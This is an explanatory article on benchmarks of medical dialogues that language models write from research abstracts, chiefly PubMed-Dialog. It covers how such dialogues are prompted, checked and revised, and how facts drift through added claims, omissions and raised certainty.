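# Benchmark dialogues written by a language model from research abstracts, and repeated checking for factual errors

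## What these benchmarks are and why language models write them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare several AI models. Benchmarks for conversational models put the questions inside dialogues. Paid workers wrote these dialogues for years, but increasingly researchers use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The model is given a document and writes a conversation about it, which is then used to test other models. Any mistake in the conversation becomes part of the test, so builders check the dialogues, often with a language model, then rewrite the ones that fail and check them again.

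The dialogues are grounded, which means their answers should rest on a given source text. Here the source is the abstract of a research paper, but other grounded dialogues can use an encyclopedia article or a technical manual. People often give an AI assistant a document that is newer or more specialized than the model's training data and ask about it. A grounded benchmark tests whether the model's answers draw on the document.

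PubMed-Dialog is a benchmark of this kind for medicine. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, built it from recent abstracts in PubMed, the public database of biomedical papers. They needed a test for KEDiT, their method of adapting a language model to use outside documents. KEDiT compresses a document into a short list of numerical vectors and trains small add-on modules to use them. These modules amount to less than 2% of the model's parameters. OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the dialogues from a fixed prompt, and three rounds of scoring and rewriting followed. The benchmark has about 10,900 dialogues, averaging 4.36 question-and-answer turns. The team used 80% of them for training, 10% for validation during development and 10% for testing.

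GPT-4o was a leading model at the time, and OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) called it the company's "new flagship model". It has since fallen well behind. OpenAI (2026) withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. In the November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. The error counts from PubMed-Dialog therefore apply to dialogues written by a 2024 model, and a newer model may well make fewer errors.

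### What a test item contains

One dialogue yields several test items. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from IBM Research, defines an item as a user's question together with everything before it in the conversation, so the item for the fifth question includes the first four questions and their answers. Its 110 conversations average 7.7 turns and give 842 items.

A grounded item also has a source text and usually a reference response, which is the answer stored in the benchmark for a scorer to compare with the tested model's answer. One item in PubMed-Dialog's test set comes from an abstract on liver cancer, which concludes that ascorbic acid (vitamin C) could reduce liver injury and improve the effect of an immunotherapy drug by boosting a certain population of immune cells. In the dialogue, a user asks how immunotherapy works against this cancer, what its side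 effects are and whether anything can limit the damage to the liver. The assistant answers each question and brings up ascorbic acid in its third answer. The user then asks whether the approach improves overall outcomes. GPT-4o answered that preliminary findings point to a possible benefit, through the immune cells, and that further clinical evaluation is needed. One model that Zhang and colleagues tested answered that ascorbic acid had been shown to improve patients' overall survival.

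The simplest scores count shared words. Unigram F1, one of three such scores in the KEDiT experiments, combines precision P, the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference response, with recall R, the share of the reference response's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This formula uses the reference response in place of the abstract, so an error in the reference response becomes part of the standard. GPT-4o also wrote the assistant's earlier answers in the conversation, and the tested model has to build on them even if they are wrong.

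### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

A dialogue is faithful if its source text supports what it says, and factually accurate if what it says is true or established. Suppose an abstract describes a trial in which a new tablet lowered blood pressure, and the dialogue adds that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke. The addition is accurate, but it is unfaithful if the abstract doesn't mention strokes. If a typing error in the abstract turned a fall of 4 points into a fall of 14, a dialogue that repeats the 14 is faithful but inaccurate.

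*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) formally defines the first notion. Let K be the set of source statements available at some point in the conversation, and u the assistant's next utterance. Then u is faithful to K if Γ ⊨ u for some non-empty subset Γ of K, which means that u cannot be false while every statement in Γ is true. The definition does not require the statements in K to be true.

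This strict standard gives "hallucination" a wider meaning than its everyday one. In an earlier audit, *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) applied the word to any response that the source cannot fully verify, "even if it is true in the real world". A helpful sentence of textbook background therefore counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't support it.

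In medical research, faithfulness and accuracy can conflict. Medical papers report new findings, and some contradict what doctors believed. A dialogue that faithfully conveys such a finding will look inaccurate to anyone who compares it with established knowledge. Zhang and colleagues scored faithfulness and accuracy separately in their validation rounds, and a dialogue had to do well on both.

### When people wrote the dialogues

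The best-known human-written collection is *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired up crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In each pair, the apprentice played a curious learner and the wizard played the expert. Before each of the wizard's replies, a search system showed the wizard passages from Wikipedia. The wizard clicked on the most relevant sentence, or on an option for using none, and then wrote an answer. The team told wizards not to simply parrot the passage, and to present what they had read in a fun and engaging way. The topics ranged from commuting to Gouda cheese. The collection contains 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 messages, and it became a common test for grounded conversation. Zhang and colleagues tested KEDiT on it too.

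Most of the wizards' answers went beyond their source. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, two linguists reviewed 200 answers and found 19.7% wholly unsupported and another 42.3% partly unsupported, 62% in all. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 answers put the total at 74.4%. For FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues ran a larger audit of the collection and found hallucination in 71.4% of the responses; only 20.9% were faithful.

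About half of the hallucinated material in the linguists' sample consisted of opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which is roughly what one would expect from people told to be engaging. In one dialogue, for example, the apprentice asks whether the wizard surfs. The source sentence is a definition of surfing, and the wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf", which may have been true of the person typing. The 71.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the wizards got facts wrong.

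Such answers are poor reference responses for a test of faithfulness, though, because they reward a model for inventing a hobby. Models trained on them also learn to invent such details. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on these dialogues, 81.2% of 200 sampled responses went beyond the source.

FaithDial was an attempt to repair the dialogues. Ten trained crowdworkers went through 5,649 of them and rewrote 84.7% of the wizards' responses to make them faithful while keeping the conversation natural. A linguistics student reviewed samples of their work every day. Three new workers then judged 500 of the edited responses and, by majority vote, found 94.4% faithful, while the other 5.6% still contained unsupported material.

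That last figure is a fairer comparison for a language model than the 71.4%, because the FaithDial editors were trying to stay faithful to a source text, as the model must. Even so, human-written dialogues are not free of errors.

### Why builders turned to models

People still write grounded benchmarks, but the results are small. For MTRAG, skilled annotators wrote questions, chatted with a live system and corrected its draft answers as they went, repairing 92% of the turns. Katsis and colleagues concede that producing data by hand "does not scale well", and their benchmark has only 110 conversations, about a hundredth as many as PubMed-Dialog. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a later benchmark of the same type, has 666 items and lists eight annotators in its acknowledgements. The paper admits that with so few annotators, the conversations are likely to carry their biases.

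Questions written by a language model cost far less than questions written by people. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) puts the cost of generating 17,880 question-answer pairs at $14.34, against roughly $6,000 for the same work by hand. The pairs were training data rather than a test. The estimate for human labour assumes a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day, so the gap would be many times wider at a doctor's rates.

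Cheap questions can also make a usable test. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to write exam questions from any documents a user supplies. Its developers recreated seven subject exams from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, for under $15 in total, and the new exams ranked eight models in the same order as the originals. Eight models is a small sample, though, and the quality of the questions was uneven. Human annotators checked some 2,000 questions that various models had written with the tool and judged about 85% valid on average, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the source.

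For specialized subjects, finding qualified people is a further obstacle. A crowdworker can chat about Gouda cheese with a Wikipedia paragraph on the screen, but few people could write four good questions and answers about the liver cancer abstract, which concerns ferroptosis, a form of cell death, and the genes that govern it. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a survey of the field, describes expert annotation as slow and expensive. The carefully annotated collections of doctor-patient conversations that it reviews contain from tens to a few hundred encounters.

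Their survey puts privacy first among the reasons for generating clinical conversations. Real consultations are confidential, and removing identifying details is costly and imperfect. Generated conversations can be shared freely because they involve no real patient. *SynDocDis* (2026), which generates discussions between physicians, cites the privacy laws HIPAA in the United States and GDPR in the European Union as barriers to using real ones.

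This argument applies only in part to PubMed-Dialog. Its abstracts were already public, so there were no patient records to protect. The team did avoid having to collect questions from real patients or doctors, but as a result, no real person asked the questions in the benchmark. Apartsin and Aperstein say the field's central limitation is that most studies test their systems only on synthetic conversations, and *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026) warns against letting such dialogues replace validation on real consultations.

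The remaining reason to have language models write benchmarks is that they can write questions about new material. Language models train on much of the public internet, including published benchmarks, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability being tested. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks models, now bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or withheld answers. Another solution is to have a language model write questions about documents newer than the models under test. The YourBench team gathered 7,368 documents for this purpose, all dated after 1 March 2025. Zhang and colleagues likewise chose recent research for PubMed-Dialog because they wanted to test models on knowledge that was not in their training data.

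How much protection this gives is debatable. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, calls the usual defence "weaker than it looks". Using recent documents rules out direct overlap with a model's training data but does not reduce the biases of machine-written text. The standard contamination check, which searches for matching runs of words, also misses models trained on a reworded copy of a test. The protection also weakens over time. PubMed-Dialog has been public since 2025, so the training data of any later model may include its dialogues and reference responses.

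## How a model turns an abstract into a dialogue

Each PubMed-Dialog conversation began with a filter that selected a research article. GPT-4o received the article's abstract with a fixed set of instructions, then wrote a first draft of the complete conversation, including the user's questions. The abstract was its only source, so anything else in the draft came from what the model retained from training, which may be wrong.

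### Choosing the articles

The filter follows an older benchmark. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) collected two groups of research papers whose form showed that they pose a clear question and answer it. Papers in the first group had a question mark in the title, as in "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" They also had a structured abstract, one with headings such as Methods and Results, that included a conclusion. The conclusion served as the researchers' own answer to the question in the title. About 760,000 articles in PubMed had questions for titles at the time, and some 120,000 of those had structured abstracts. Papers in the second group had titles that state a finding in the present tense. A program turned these titles into questions.

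*Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* describes the PubMed-Dialog filter only as similar to this one. The liver cancer article, *Metabolomics reveals ascorbic acid inhibits ferroptosis in hepatocytes* by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), would qualify for the second group because its title is a statement with the verb "reveals" and its abstract has a conclusion.

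Such a filter suits a dialogue writer because every abstract that passes has a definite finding to discuss. But it doesn't screen for the size or soundness of the study, and it probably favors positive results. When Jin and colleagues turned statement titles into questions, 92.8% of the answers were "yes", compared with 55.2% for the 1,000 question titles they labelled by hand. If PubMed-Dialog has many articles with statement titles, most of its conversations are about effects the researchers did find. Zhang and colleagues mention another bias, that PubMed over-represents the views of academics and under-represents those of clinicians and patients.

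In PubMedQA's main test, the model doesn't see the abstract's conclusion and has to work out the answer from the rest of the text. Jin and colleagues examined 200 questions and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. In PubMed-Dialog, the source text for both GPT-4o and the models under test includes the conclusion, so a model can answer well by paraphrasing the abstract's last sentence.

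GPT-4o received only the paper's abstract. This keeps the later checking manageable, because a checker has only one short text to read. It also means that a true detail counts as unsupported if it appears in the paper but not in the abstract.

### What the instructions ask for

For every abstract, GPT-4o received the same system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before any other input. The prompt told it to play an assistant with access to a medical document that the user can't see, and to write both sides of their conversation in a single response. Because GPT-4o had already read the abstract when it wrote the user's questions, they can lead straight to the findings, which a real patient's questions often wouldn't.

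The prompt required at least two or three exchanges per dialogue, and the dialogues are longer than that on average. The test set has about 1,090 dialogues, with roughly 4,750 assistant answers in total.

Several instructions keep the dialogue from revealing that it is based on a document. Neither speaker may mention the document or use phrases such as "according to the text" and "the study", and the assistant has to present the content as general knowledge. These rules exist because the benchmark imitates a situation in which a person asks about an illness and the system looks up a paper that the person has never heard of. That person wouldn't ask how many mice were in the third group, and a conversation full of such questions would test reading comprehension instead.

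Phrases like "in a study of ten patients" help the listener judge how strong the evidence for a claim is. Without them, a single new result sounds like settled medicine. This problem is worse for PubMed-Dialog than it would be for a benchmark based on textbooks, because PubMed-Dialog draws on recent research, much of which no one will have replicated yet.

GPT-4o also had to avoid the document's specific facts, terms, abbreviations, dates, numbers and names, because these might reveal the source. An assistant can't answer from a document while avoiding its facts, and GPT-4o evidently did not take the rule literally. The liver cancer dialogue leaves out the abstract's numbers but keeps the abbreviations HCC (hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common liver cancer) and irAEs (immune-related adverse events). A builder might also want to leave out numbers because answers copied from the abstract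 would reward models for copying. But numbers are among the easiest things to check, since a program can search the abstract for them. A phrase such as "may reduce liver injury" is harder to verify than a percentage, though it is also harder to get wrong.

Telling the model to cover a range of aspects of the topic can lead it to add material from memory. An abstract usually reports on one study, but a curious user also wants to know how the treatment works and what its side effects are. If the abstract doesn't explain these, the model has to supply the answers itself. Without the instruction, though, the model could write four versions of the same question about the same result.

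At most one answer may be long, and the others have to stay under 30 words. GPT-4o kept to this in the liver cancer dialogue, where the four answers have 29, 27, 26 and 31 words. Short answers are natural in a chat and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. However, a writer short of space is likely to cut qualifications such as "in mice" first.

The last instruction is that GPT-4o should avoid overconfidence, give no medical advice or diagnosis, and encourage the user to consult a professional. Leaving this out would be hard to justify in a medical dataset, particularly one used mostly for training. Caution also often makes the dialogue more faithful to the abstract, because research abstracts tend to be tentative. But the instruction applies whatever the abstract contains, so a cautious answer can understate a firm result from a large trial, and the recommendation to see a doctor nearly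 always adds something that isn't in the abstract.

In their prompt, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer on the basis of the document's knowledge, but they did not forbid it from adding knowledge of its own. They left removing unsupported material to the validation rounds.

### The liver cancer dialogue, answer by answer

Sun and colleagues studied liver damage in patients who received immunotherapy together with a targeted drug, which blocks particular molecules in cancer cells. According to their abstract, they analyzed liver tissue from ten patients before and after treatment. Patients with severe liver injury had less ascorbic acid in their samples than patients with mild injury. In mice with tumors that received the same kind of treatment, adding ascorbic acid reduced liver damage. In a separate comparison, mice that received only ascorbic acid had more of one type of immune cell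 than mice that received a salt solution. The researchers concluded that ascorbic acid could reduce liver injury and improve the effect of immunotherapy.

The table sorts the claims in the four assistant answers. The dialogue is from the test set, so this is the version after validation, and its wording may differ from the first draft.

| Topic of the answer | Supported by the abstract | From GPT-4o's memory | Open to dispute |
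|---|---|---|---|
| How immunotherapy works | Drugs against the protein PD-1 are a treatment for this cancer | The treatment activates the immune system against cancer cells | Whether such drugs are "commonly used"; Sun and colleagues call only the combination with targeted drugs increasingly popular |
| Side effects | Immune-related side effects occur, and the liver can suffer | Fatigue, skin reactions and digestive problems | Whether managing side effects is a "crucial" part of treatment; the researchers call it important to look for solutions |
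| Limiting liver injury | Ascorbic acid may reduce the injury by preventing a process that damages liver cells | Ascorbic acid is vitamin C | Whether this applies to patients |
| Effect on overall outcomes | Ascorbic acid may make immunotherapy work better by increasing certain immune cells | Further clinical evaluation is needed | Whether "overall efficacy" goes beyond the finding, and whether "reduces liver injury" is too firm |

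Most of the first two answers is background from GPT-4o's training. A doctor might say the same things, but they are unfaithful under FaithDial's strict definition. The full paper supports some of this background. In their discussion, Sun and colleagues list the skin, liver, gut, endocrine glands and lungs among the organs that immunotherapy can affect. GPT-4o was not given that passage, so its mention of skin and digestive problems matches the paper without coming from it. The answers also mention fatigue, which is not on the list.

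The third answer is the closest to the abstract and the hardest to judge. The user asks whether anything can limit the liver injury that immunotherapy causes, presumably in people. GPT-4o answers that adding ascorbic acid to the treatment may help. This repeats an overstatement in the abstract's conclusion, which doesn't mention that the protective effect was observed in mice, as the results section reports. Without misreading the abstract, a checker will pass the answer if they compare it with the conclusion, but could reasonably object if they compare it with the results.

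The words "vitamin C" are correct but may mislead, because many readers will think of tablets, while the mice in the study received injections into the abdomen every two days. This detail is in the paper's methods section but not its abstract, so a checker who has only the abstract can't notice the problem.

The fourth answer is the reference response to the question of whether the approach improves overall outcomes. The abstract doesn't report survival or tumor size, so a strictly faithful assistant would have to say that the answer is unknown. In the full paper, which had five mice in each group, tumors were smallest in the mice that got ascorbic acid on top of the two drugs. The abstract claims a better effect but omits this evidence, and its only related result is the one about immune cells. GPT-4o opened with "preliminary findings suggest", which fairly describes a small study in mice,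 but then wrote that ascorbic acid "reduces" liver injury where the researchers wrote "could reduce". Whether the opening phrase makes up for the firmer verb is a matter of judgment.

The call for further clinical evaluation is sensible and fits the instruction to be cautious, but it isn't in the abstract. Zhang and colleagues still use it to judge answers when they discuss this example. They praise the answer from their own system, KEDiT, for pointing out that further trials are needed, and call another model's answer less thorough because it doesn't. A model that stuck strictly to the abstract would have received the same criticism.

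Sorting claims in this way doesn't catch omissions. For example, the dialogue never mentions the targeted drug that the patients and the treated mice received along with immunotherapy. Because they received both, the study can't show how much of the liver injury was due to immunotherapy alone.

### Designs that leave more to check against

PubMed-Dialog does not record which sentence in the abstract each answer is based on, so every checker has to do this kind of comparison from scratch. Other builders give the model different material or have it write in a different order, which makes some of their checks much simpler.

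Chun, Aristombayeva and colleagues (2026), in *TRILOGUE*, also generate the whole dialogue from a text, but they add the record afterwards. Their benchmark tests whether models can spot false statements in spoken conversation, so some dialogues must contain errors. They started with 12,013 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh, many of which came with a second version that a language model had rewritten to include false information. A model turned either the original or the altered version into a podcast-style conversation, usually of 14 to 20 short turns. Of the 11,957 dialogues the team kept, 8,246 came from altered articles.

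Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked each dialogue turn by turn against the original article, even if the dialogue came from the altered one. It marked the turns that contained a claim worth checking and labelled each claim as true, false or impossible to settle from the article. For each true or false claim, it also copied the sentence that settles it, so a person reviewing the label can start from one turn and one sentence. Human annotators who examined 600 of the dialogues agreed with the true-or-false labels 92.8% to 94.4% of the time, depending on the language.

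Under this scheme, the remark about fatigue in the liver cancer dialogue would get the third label, which seems right. The labels are less informative about where an error arose, because mistakes in the altered article and any that the model may have added when writing the conversation both count as false.

PubMed-Dialog requests a whole dialogue with a single prompt. *Dialogue Benchmark Generation from Knowledge Graphs with Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Omar, Mangukiya and Mansour, 2025) argues against this approach because the model has to pick the facts, write the questions, find the answers and make the conversation flow all at once. Weaker models can't do all of this, and one mistake may mean starting again.

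The Chatty-Gen system divides the work into stages. It draws on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, a triple might link the singer Celine Dion to a town through the relation "birthplace". The model first writes separate questions about a subject and names the triple each question is based on, and a program confirms that the triple exists. Next, the model writes a database query to retrieve the answer to each question. After that, it turns the questions into a conversation, mainly by replacing the subject's name with a pronoun, so the second question might become "Where was she born?" If a stage's output fails its check, the model gets up to three attempts before the system moves on to another subject.

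In the setup that Omar and colleagues prefer, the system removes the object, which is the answer, from each triple before passing it to the model. The model therefore can't misstate an answer, and a program can do most of the checking. The model can still write a question that doesn't quite match its triple, in which case the database returns a correct fact that answers a different question.

This would be difficult to do for medical abstracts. Someone would have to convert each abstract into triples, and a triple such as "ascorbic acid, reduces, liver injury" can't include qualifiers such as "could" or "in mice". The conversion would introduce the same changes that the checks are supposed to catch.

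A script can include such qualifications, and *DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee et al., 2025) has the model write one before the conversation. The benchmark consists of discussions among four to seven people about quantities that keep changing, such as the budget for a science fair. In one discussion, Alex raises the number of handouts he needs from 15 to 20 while Chen is out of the room, so Chen is now wrong about the total cost. When the researchers asked models to write such conversations directly, the numbers often became inconsistent and the models lost track of who knew what.

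The model starts with a math problem and a list of changes to its numbers. A random process determines who leaves the room and when, and the pieces are combined into a script. Two language models solve the problem from the script, and the team discards the script if their answers differ. A model then writes the conversation, with instructions to include everything in the script and to add nothing that might change the answer. The PubMed-Dialog prompt has no equivalent of the second instruction.

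This order splits one hard check into two easier ones: whether the answer is right for the script, and whether the conversation matches the script. Ghosh and colleagues had graduate students review 66 samples. The students found the script, question and answer valid in 91.1% of cases, and every conversation they evaluated matched its script. With a sample this small, a mismatch rate of 4% could have gone unnoticed, but the result suggests that most errors arise before the conversation is written. A builder working from abstracts could try the same order by having a model list the claims, including their hedges and the species studied, and checking the list before writing any dialogue. But unlike the script for the fictional science fair, this list can misrepresent a real paper.

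The closest medical counterpart is MediLongChat, which Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) present in *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue*. It tests a model's memory of a patient's history over many visits. The team compiled information on common diseases, their complications and the typical time between them, and human reviewers corrected it. A language model used this information to produce a timeline of illnesses for each invented patient. It then wrote the consultations one at a time. For each visit, it received only a description of the patient and the facts of that visit, such as the date, illness and treatment, so that it couldn't include details from other visits. The benchmark covers 80 patients with about 15 to 20 consultations each.

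When reviewers correct the disease information, the correction affects every patient with that disease. Dates, diagnoses and treatments in a consultation are easy to compare with the timeline. The rest is harder to check, because the model has to invent most of a consultation's roughly 50 exchanges from a handful of facts. An invented headache does no harm in a fictional patient, but a wrong explanation of what causes headaches would be a medical error that checking against the timeline wouldn't catch.

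Hu and colleagues also generated the patient records without the reviewed disease information. The faithfulness score, which measures how similar in meaning the generated text is to the information supplied, fell from 0.635 to 0.442. The score for medical correctness, which a language model assigned, fell only from 0.930 to 0.920. The generator had apparently learned enough medicine in training to write plausible records without the disease information. If so, a high score for medical correctness is weak evidence that a generator used its source.

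## How facts change between the abstract and the dialogue

Factual drift is any change between the source and the dialogue in what is claimed, or in how firmly or broadly it is claimed. The table gives an example of each of six kinds. The examples are all made up, as is the trial they refer to, in which 60 women aged 50 to 65 with migraine took either magnesium tablets or a placebo.

| Kind of drift | Abstract (constructed) | Dialogue (constructed) |
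|---|---|---|
| Added claim | Women who took magnesium had fewer attacks. | Women who took magnesium had fewer attacks and slept better. |
| Omission | Attacks became rarer, but three women stopped because of diarrhea. | Attacks became rarer. |
| Raised certainty | Magnesium may prevent some attacks. | Magnesium prevents some attacks. |
| Widened scope | Magnesium reduced attacks in women aged 50 to 65. | Magnesium reduces attacks in people with migraine. |
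| Contradiction | Magnesium did not shorten attacks. | Magnesium shortened attacks. |
| Inconsistency between turns | Three of the women stopped because of diarrhea. | Second answer: "Few people stop because of side effects." Fourth answer: "Most people stop because of side effects." |

One sentence can contain several kinds. "Magnesium prevents migraine" is too certain and too broad, and it leaves out the diarrhea.

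The first validation round of PubMed-Dialog gives a rough idea of how common drift was in GPT-4o's drafts. Each of the 10,930 dialogues received three scores from 1 to 5. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* reports that 18.5% scored below 5 for agreement with the abstract, 6.5% for factual accuracy and 0.4% for internal consistency. But the score for agreement with the abstract doesn't distinguish an invented side effect from a missing "may". Other researchers have measured some kinds of drift separately, but mostly in single sentences or summaries, so we can only infer how their results apply to dialogues.

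### Added claims

As in the liver cancer dialogue, a model adds background from memory when the questions go beyond the abstract. It also adds claims by following conversational habits. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue is Better Than Monologue*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn 12,000 PubMed articles and 10,200 medical exam questions into conversations between doctors and patients. They told the model not to introduce new information. One exam question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has a "gravid uterus", which only means that she is pregnant. In the dialogue, the doctor tells her that her uterus "is growing as expected". Doctors do say such things, but the exam question doesn't mention growth.

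The best evidence on dialogues comes from a study of podcast scripts, *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy, 2026). The study used about 1,500 documents, 300 each from academic, legal, policy, financial and medical sources. Five language models turned them into conversations in which a host asks questions and an expert answers. GPT-4o then scored every turn from 1 (entirely unfaithful to the document) to 5 (faithful).

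GPT-4o's scripts had the highest average, 3.89. Because GPT-4o was also the judge, the team repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, which also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own. Across the models, scripts based on academic papers had the lowest average, 3.38, and those based on policy documents had the highest, 4.05. Dutta and colleagues suspect that a model's prior knowledge of a field affects how closely it follows a document.

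Some of the unsupported material is true. Google's NotebookLM, a tool that makes podcasts from documents, wrote a script about *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models. The script correctly mentions ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy, but this can't have come from the paper because ChatGPT didn't exist in 2017.

Ten people also rated 328 of the turns, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.63 with GPT-4o's. The average ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to which scripts are more faithful, but they don't show what share of sentences are false or unsupported. The documents were 2 to 50 pages long. A model working from an abstract has less text to keep track of, but it runs out of material sooner.

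### How often models add claims to a source they are given

More recent models still add unsupported claims, at rates that depend heavily on the test. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, published soon after Gemini 3 Pro's release in November 2025, describes a test run by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting such claims. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles, with instructions to use only the given passage, and a detection program flags the summaries it classifies as unfaithful. It flagged 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries and over 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 3.3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Rates were higher for long and complex articles.

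Vectara has a second ranking, FaithJudge, which includes the model that wrote PubMed-Dialog. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a language model judges the responses using examples that people have labelled. The tasks are summarizing, answering questions and describing data in words. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 15.85% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, compared with 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the tasks involves writing a dialogue, and a dialogue with four answers probably leaves more room for unsupported claims than a short summary does.

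Google's test is harder. In FACTS Grounding, a model writes a long answer based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning, describes the scoring. A filter first disqualifies answers that don't address the request, so that a model can't win by writing almost nothing. Each judge model then decides whether the answer as a whole is grounded in the document, yes or no. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report the results next to those of a separate test in which models answer factual questions from memory:

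| Model | Passed when given a document | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |

Between a quarter and two fifths of the answers based on a document failed. The share of unsupported sentences is much lower, because one is enough to fail a long answer and some answers may have failed for not addressing the request.

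The two columns measure different abilities. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on factual knowledge but somewhat lower on keeping to a document. In results that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining to answer. The model had no source text in that test, so the 59% doesn't measure how often it would add claims to an abstract. Guessing still matters when a dialogue goes beyond its abstract, because the added claims are only as reliable as the model's memory.

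The results from Vectara and Google are about a year old and predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone building a benchmark with a newer model would have to measure its error rate on the actual task.

### Omissions

Every dialogue leaves something out, since four short answers can't hold a whole abstract. This is harmless if the missing detail is the name of a laboratory method, but not if it is a side effect or the fact that the subjects were mice. PubMed-Dialog's word limit and its ban on specific numbers and names make omissions more likely. A finding may also be left out because the user never asks about it.

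Omissions are also easy to miss. A checker can confirm that the abstract supports every sentence in the dialogue and still not notice that the dialogue leaves out the abstract's main caveat.

Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes*, looked at which parts of a medical case appear in dialogues written by GPT-4o. They gave the model a clinical history for each of 47 diseases and asked for a conversation in Japanese, with 25 turns each for the doctor and the patient. Three internists read the dialogues and counted an element as present only if all three found it. The main complaint and its course appeared in all 47 dialogues and the diagnosis in 45. Test results appeared in 27, physical examination findings in 15, and the course of treatment in none.

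Yanagita and colleagues recorded only what was in the dialogues, without comparing it with the histories, so their results don't show that diagnoses survive the conversion and treatments don't. They had also told the model to state the disease, which explains why it nearly always did. The missing treatments may never have been in the histories. The dialogues' short length was probably also part of the reason, because brief mentions of treatment began to appear when the team tried 50 and 100 turns per speaker, though those longer dialogues were repetitive.

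Liu and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to include all the information from the source in each dialogue, and 32 people, some of them medical students, rated how well a sample of the dialogues did so. They judged that 74% of the dialogues based on articles and 79% of those based on exam questions preserved all the essential information, while 3% to 4% omitted or distorted most or all of the core information. The dialogue about the pregnant woman omits her age, although the prompt specifically asked for personal details.

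A model that adds little to its source may still leave out much of it. Dutta and colleagues also scored how much of each document's important content the podcast scripts covered. GPT-4o averaged 4.81 out of 5. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, averaged only 2.75, even though its scripts were about as faithful as those of the similarly sized Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 4.37 for coverage. GPT-4o had a whole podcast to fill, though, and would presumably have covered less under PubMed-Dialog's word limits.

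### Raised certainty

Researchers choose words such as "may", "suggests" and "appears" to show how strong their evidence is. If a model drops one of these words, the topic and direction of the finding stay the same, but the claim becomes stronger than the evidence supports.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens when models reword text. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For an original text and its rewritten version, the change in certainty is

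δ = c(rewritten) − c(original)

A positive δ means the rewritten version is more certain. Certainty distortion is the share of texts in a collection with a nonzero δ, so it includes both increases and decreases in certainty.

In practice, nobody can determine a precise value for c, so the team had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the certainty of the two versions without being told which was the original. It used a five-point scale, from one text being clearly more certain to the other being clearly more certain, with "no clear difference" in the middle. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel out any bias toward the text that came first.

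In the experiment, five models paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences in the style of a New York Times report and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

| Task | Lowest certainty distortion | Highest certainty distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing science | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Rewriting science as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
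| Paraphrasing radiology | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplifying radiology | 12.5% | 26.8% |

News style gave the highest rates. Two of the models tended to replace cautious verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered". Journalists also do this, but apparently less often. The same judge found a change in certainty in 23.9% of human-written news sentences about the findings. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists had other goals and more context.

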